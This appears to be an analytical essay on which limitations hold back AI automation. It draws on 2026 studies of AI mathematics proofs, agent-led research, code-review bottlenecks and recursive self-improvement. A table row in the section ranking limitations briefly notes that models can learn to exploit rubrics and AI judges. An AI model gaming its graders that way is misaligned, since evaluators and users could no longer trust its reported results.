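Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The file states a theorem and gives every step of the argument, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the whole proof. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that mathematicians therefore don't need to trust the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result is important.

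Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library ran the 17 million lines through several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had long agreed that the problem was important.

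Checking the proof in Lean doesn't show who had the idea. Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of that proof doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he found a chain of transformations to replace that step, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. But Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude with the chain. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. He also works for Anthropic and made his announcement the day after its shares began trading, so he has an interest in praising Claude. Outsiders may soon be able to judge for themselves, since Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as Zvi reported in *AI #196*.

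Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new, so a correct proof copied from a paper would pass. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found the solutions in existing papers.

A milder version of this problem came up in August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. According to commentary Zvi collected in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Zvi concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right question.

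If so, knowing which problems are ripe has become very valuable. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, warned in September that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. There would be little reason for this fear if models were already good at finding those directions themselves.

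### 68 problems on a fixed budget

Companies tend to announce successes without saying how many attempts failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* made this complaint about Astra's ten results and called for testing models on a set of open problems chosen in advance and counting every failure.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested models on 68 Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of 1,217 such problems, chose them from the 652 that were still unsolved. According to Epoch AI, he chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computation, 72 hours and an offline library of 476,000 papers, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean.

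Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's score was therefore 3%, compared with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems are hard but have known answers.

Epoch AI also let Astra try again with bigger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more problems, for a total of five. It succeeded in all ten of its attempts at two of the five, and in four of ten at the other three. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

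Having to write everything in Lean probably lowers these scores. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep theorem from scratch. A model with the right idea could easily reach its spending limit before finishing such a translation.

By 29 October, after about two months, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems that Bloom had picked for difficulty and interest. Many of the solutions came in a single release by OpenAI. This is strong evidence that models can find solutions original enough for a good journal, but not that they can choose questions, because Erdős posed the problems and Bloom judged which were important.

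### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group addresses one problem, OpenAI published something on about 9% of the problems it tried. That isn't quite a success rate, since OpenAI left out minor results and included partial ones, but it is much more informative than a list of ten successes.

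The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to an algebra question open since the 1940s.

It is less clear how many of the manuscripts are right. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one paper contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are about 2% of the total, but that is a minimum, because it counts only one day's corrections. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released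 without full verification. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings.

The results with Lean proofs have much better support. One other claim in the release, that the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of primes, is never zero in a certain region, gained unexpected support in November. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this claim, so it is true even if OpenAI's argument for it has a mistake.

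Mathematicians have also complained about the number of papers and how hard it is to learn anything from them. OpenAI chose what to publish, but specialists still have to work out which of the 372 groups contain an idea that other people can use and which only settle a question. A model that was good at recognising what matters could have done much of this sorting and explained its choices. Epoch AI also relied on mathematicians' opinions to separate results by significance, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes its other set of open problems.

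### An enzyme that two groups found

Anthropic's enzyme discovery is better evidence that a model can notice something important, if Claude really made it independently. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how agents searched a huge database of genetic material for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

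One agent found a series of repeated DNA sequences, each about 200 letters long, next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene-editing tool CRISPR came from a bacterial system that also has repeated DNA, so the finding could be useful. Conventional software sorts genes by features a scientist has specified, so it would miss an oddity nobody thought to specify.

Nobody knows yet what the system does. Anthropic published the work as a preprint, without peer review. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary.

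Days after the announcement in September, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but they had used Claude for much of the work and shown it a draft manuscript and his dissertation. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times, says reporters reviewed messages and figures that seem to support his account. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, said many people in the field already knew about these systems.

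Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence.

Who found the repeats first matters a lot for scientific credit but not for judging Claude's abilities. If Claude found them without help, it did what a good computational biologist had done, even if later. But it may only have recalled them if its training data included Mestre's drafts. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude spotted the repeats while reading raw DNA, and that particular signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. This evidence favours an independent discovery, though all of it comes from Anthropic, and a partial memory of the system could also have led Claude to examine those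 sequences more closely. An outside audit of the training data would help show which happened, as would giving the same search to another developer's model that had never seen either group's work.

Anthropic has also reported that one of its models proposed an *E. coli* protein as a new antibiotic target and that lab tests supported the idea, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. AISI wanted to see a higher share of AI-generated hypotheses hold up. One success doesn't show what that share is, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other hypotheses failed.

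### Two research questions and two rejections

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the research process at once. It gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent got six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computation for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper.

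| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering, from reviewing the literature to repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their starting hypotheses were much like those of the human researchers, and both papers scored at least as high on originality as on any other criterion, so a shortage of new ideas was not the main problem.

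The agents lacked judgement about those ideas. Both began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and gave it up when the result was poor. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. One author complained that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

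The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviews included many of the faults that human experts later found, but listed fatal faults alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A good researcher would have seen that one criticism invalidated the paper and that most of the others could wait.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, may have preferred their own approach, and co-wrote the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same faults, so the first harness is less likely to have caused them. But developers have since released stronger models, and Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would be worth testing on new questions of the same kind. Until someone does that, the study is better evidence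 about the models of mid-2026 than about those at the end of the year.

### AI ideas and papers before human judges

Controlled comparisons have also found that AI ideas can look better than they are. In "Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?" (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had more than 100 language-processing researchers write ideas or judge human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The judges rated the AI's ideas more novel than the experts', though perhaps slightly less feasible.

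In a follow-up study, "The Ideation-Execution Gap" (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it, spending about 100 hours on average. Afterward, the scores of the AI's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, which erased the AI's lead. Some of the AI's ideas had sounded original but didn't work or needed impractical experiments. These studies used a model from 2024, so the size of the gap may have changed a lot. The method is still sound, and it shows why ratings of untested ideas are weak evidence of insight.

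AISI also suggested watching for AI-written papers in top journals. Kirgis and colleagues describe two conference successes from before that study came out. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology's system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading language-processing conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

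Acceptance depends a lot on luck, however. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. As with essay prizes, a company can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance that at least one gets in. Registering every submission beforehand would solve this problem.

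### How much ordinary work needs originality

The joke that AI may solve the Riemann Hypothesis before it can reliably plan a weekend trip is now at least half true, and planning the trip is closer to what most people do for a living. AISI is surely right that "much real-world labour benefits from original insights", but work can benefit from insight without requiring it. An accountant who invents a better way to reconcile accounts helps her company, but the company could have kept closing its books for years without it.

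Jobs in the life, physical and social sciences make up only about 1% of US employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Engineers, designers, strategists and many others also need new ideas, so a larger share of cognitive labour depends on originality, though probably still a minority. The failures on the Remote Labor Index also suggest that much of this labour depends on other abilities, since a more inventive agent could still have delivered crude drawings and corrupt files. Originality may matter much more to whether AI can speed up AI research, which is AISI's other reason for including it.

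Ordinary jobs need smaller versions of the same abilities, and a company would quickly miss them if its staff stopped using them. An accountant chooses a question when she wonders why a supplier has stopped sending invoices. She forms a hypothesis when she suspects that freight costs are up because a carrier has charged twice. If she finds 40 discrepancies, she has to recognise the two that the finance director needs to hear about today.

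The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up too early and treated a fatal flaw as just one item on a list, which seem to be failures of this everyday judgement. If agents make the same mistakes in offices, the mistakes affect far more work than a lack of scientific genius does. But it is still a guess that they do. Models' training data covers a great many accounting problems, so they may be able to identify which discrepancies matter even if they can't distinguish a promising experiment from a poor one.

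Researchers could test whether an agent notices problems unprompted by giving it a company's books with several problems hidden in them and telling it only to look after the accounts. They would count the serious and trivial problems it raised, then compare the results with those of accountants given the same books. The trivial problems need counting because an agent that reported everything would find all the serious ones but leave somebody else to pick them out.

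## Which limitations most hold back a scaling route

An agent that remembered every correction would still be of limited use to an accountant who couldn't tell whether its work was right. To decide whether forgetting corrections or producing work that users can't check is the bigger limitation, researchers have to estimate how much work each problem keeps from being automated alone and how much the two do together.

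### A hundred tasks

Suppose a company's office work consists of 100 equally long tasks. AI already does 20 of them. Poor memory alone blocks 40, the difficulty of checking results alone blocks 10, and both together block the remaining 30.

| What developers fix | Tasks AI can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Memory | 60 |
| Checking | 30 |
| Both | 100 |

Memory is the most important limitation here, because fixing it alone adds 40 tasks, while fixing checking alone adds 10. This comparison understates the value of checking, which adds 40 tasks once memory works. Memory adds 70 once checking works. One fair way to divide the credit is to average each fix's gain over the two possible orders, which gives 55 tasks for memory and 25 for checking.

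An expert who just listed what was wrong would name memory for 70 tasks and checking for 40, a total of 110 complaints about 80 tasks. Interviews and literature reviews mostly produce counts like these.

When there are many limitations, fixing any one of them can look almost worthless. If eight limitations each block a random 30% of tasks, AI can do about 6% of them (0.7^8). Removing one limitation raises this to 8%, while removing seven raises it to 70%.

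Researchers can measure what holds an agent back on a task by helping it with one limitation at a time. For example, someone could remind it of every relevant fact, or an expert could check each result. OpenAI's context management did roughly this for memory on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's large gain suggests that a lack of memory had been holding it back.

Labelling tasks by judgement is less dependable. A much-cited 2023 study rated how many of each occupation's tasks an LLM could help people finish in half the time. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three newer models applying the same rubric produced average ratings that differed 3.6-fold. The ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lists of tasks also leave out the connections between them. An accountant may notice a duplicate charge only because she enters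 the invoices herself, so automating the data entry could make another of her tasks harder.

### The speed limit

If AI does a share *a* of the working time without using any human time, people need only 1 − *a* of an hour to produce what used to take an hour, so output per hour rises to at most 1/(1 − *a*) times its original level. At that limit, automating half the time doubles output per hour, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. In the invented company, fixing memory alone would raise the limit from 1.25 times the original output to 2.5 times.

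The time people still spend includes checking the AI's work. Suppose AI does 90% of the work, but checking it takes a third as long as people used to spend doing it. People then need 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4 of the old time, so output rises 2.5-fold instead of tenfold. A faster AI wouldn't help, but halving the checking time would make the increase fourfold.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic considers itself a clear example, because human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but companies have good reason to change it. Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks that still need people would become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them too.

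### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before it becomes part of the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

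The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment rose only about 1.7-fold. If the company had still required comments on the same share of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more than they did, its output could have grown only about 1.7-fold too. Human review was therefore a constraint, which the company got around mainly by relying on AI reviewers and quick approvals.

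It's harder to say whether skipping human review was wise. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but the study couldn't measure defects that surfaced later or whether the code became harder to maintain. Developers outside this company skip human review too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people made with AI got no outside review or comments.

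He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. This controls for lasting differences between developers and for anything that affected everyone at once. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026, so the raw doubling overstates its effect. Two other standard methods gave average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

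Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and some may have changed their working habits at the same time. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most companies would get.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This may be because older code depends more on things only long-serving staff know, which a model would have to learn on the job. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, which could explain some or all of the difference.

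### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision.

| Measure | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
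|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

They attribute the decline to people at the later stages, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. In other words, more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula for the output of one stage:

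output = (½*x*^−3 + ½*h*^−3)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the work arriving from the previous stage and *h* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *x* raises output by 21%, but even an infinite supply of *x* raises it by only 26%. (The equal weights are just for illustration.)

Demirer and colleagues estimated AI's effect by matching each new user of an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with other developers in the same week could mislead, because many of those developers may have been using AI privately. But with a year between the two groups, other changes during that year can look like effects of AI. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

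The fall from 180% more commits to 30% more releases is consistent with a human bottleneck, but doesn't prove one. A team that releases a new version every month may put more into each one. Developers may also use AI for experiments they never meant to publish. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months didn't, so either the extra apps were poor or customers hadn't found them. The data also omit most of the software that companies write for themselves.

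Neither study removed the limitation it points to. A company could do that by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams. If those teams finished more useful software than the others, a lack of review capacity was holding them back. If they didn't, the problem was probably elsewhere, such as in deciding what to build.

### Ranking the limitations

A limitation is most serious for a scaling route if it blocks a lot of work, shrinks little with more computation and has no good workaround. The table ranks five limitations by these criteria, most serious first.

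| Limitation | Work it blocks | Does computation shrink it? | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-check results | Much of management, design and strategy | Partly, since skill carries over unevenly from mathematics and code | Rubrics and AI judges, which models can learn to exploit |
| Learning on the job | Most jobs that last for months, but few one-off tasks | Partly, since better models make better use of notes | Notes, which work for facts but perhaps not for unspoken judgement |
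| Complex environments | Jobs with unclear priorities or difficult people | Unclear, because there have been few repeated trials | Fixed procedures and a human manager |
| Reliability on long tasks | Nearly all unsupervised work | Yes, but slowly at high success rates | Human checks, if they are quick |
| Original insight | A minority of jobs | Yes for finding solutions, unclear for choosing questions | People choose the questions |

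Poor reliability probably blocks the most work today. Models made mistakes in most of Benchek and colleagues' accounting tasks, for example, even though those tasks didn't require remembering the previous month. Reliability ranks fourth because time horizons have been growing quickly, but it would rank first for an employer who wanted to replace staff next year.

The order of the top two limitations is a close call. Hard-to-check results come first partly because human review became a constraint in the software studies, even though a lot of code can be tested automatically. Checking is likely to be a bigger problem in work that has no such tests. The Remote Labor Index also supports this order, since agents often missed obvious faults in their own work. But nobody has counts like those in the 100-task example for real jobs, and good counts could easily reverse the order.

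Each view of scaling also implies a different order.

| View | Most serious limitation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling will be enough | Hard-to-check results | Developers can build practice for other work, but practice needs a reliable reward |
| A component is missing | Learning on the job | A larger model still doesn't learn lasting lessons from its users |
| The foundation is wrong | Complex environments | A model that learned by imitation may fail in unfamiliar situations |
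| The workplace is the obstacle | Complex environments | Much of the information is unwritten, and a person has to take responsibility |
| Reinforcement learning is becoming too expensive | Reliability on long tasks | Longer attempts give less feedback for the same computation |

The difficulty of checking results remains important under most of these views because it makes other limitations harder to fix. For example, it may take months to discover whether a note was worth keeping, so developers can't easily reward an agent for keeping good notes. Other limitations can also make results harder to check. An agent that doesn't know a company's habits makes mistakes that look fine to an outsider, so only an experienced employee can check its work. Fixing one limitation can therefore help with another. An agent that remembered which of its reports a client had rejected, and why, could check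 the next one itself.

### AI that does AI research

If AI can do the research, developers may not have to find the fixes themselves. The ranking then changes, because it depends on the work each limitation blocks inside an AI lab. Lack of original insight moves from the bottom to near the top, since somebody has to choose which experiments should get scarce computing power. Complex environments matter less, because a lab controls its own systems and can redesign them to suit agents.

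In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

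OpenAI's other figures suggest that people still do the parts that are hardest to automate. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck, and says computing power may also become more of a constraint.

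Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If researchers did nothing but write code, and Claude wrote 80% of it instantly, their work would go at most five times as fast. A speed-up below twofold implies that AI has saved less than half of the total research time, after counting the time people spend checking and correcting its work.

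In an earlier survey, Anthropic's engineers gave a much higher figure, about fourfold. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

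1. how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities is above 1: how much algorithms improve as research effort grows, how much more productive research becomes with each point of capability, and how much capability rises as algorithms improve. Algorithms and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so the first quantity is about 1. The third is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

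They estimate that the current gain per point is about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8. If the engineers' fourfold figure is right, the gain per point is (ln 4)/16, or 0.087, and the loop has about 56% of the strength it needs to sustain progress by itself. With training computation fixed, this loop would still make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as the labs' other inputs alone would, but progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

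This conclusion depends on very uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high. If AI only doubled productivity, the gain per point would be about 4%, below either threshold. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, but that conclusion is a weak basis for predicting 2028.

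Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve everything. Suppose training a model has two parts that each use half of the computation, and AI learns to make only one of them more efficient. Even if that part no longer needed any computation, the total would only halve, so the speed limit applies here too. The acceleration would be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

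They also think AI progress is likely to accelerate first in work that software can check, such as programming and mathematics. Better results there would speed up AI research without necessarily improving AI's judgement about a client or a business plan. An AI researcher might still invent a way for models to retain what they learn after deployment. In the invented company, that would raise the number of tasks AI can do from 20 to 60, but automating the other 40 would still require a better way to check results.

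Outsiders can't follow any of this closely because, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated, and suggests tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

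Labs could also ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. If doubling the researchers would add little but doubling both would add a lot, computing power is holding back the research, and extra AI researchers wouldn't help much until they had more chips for their experiments.
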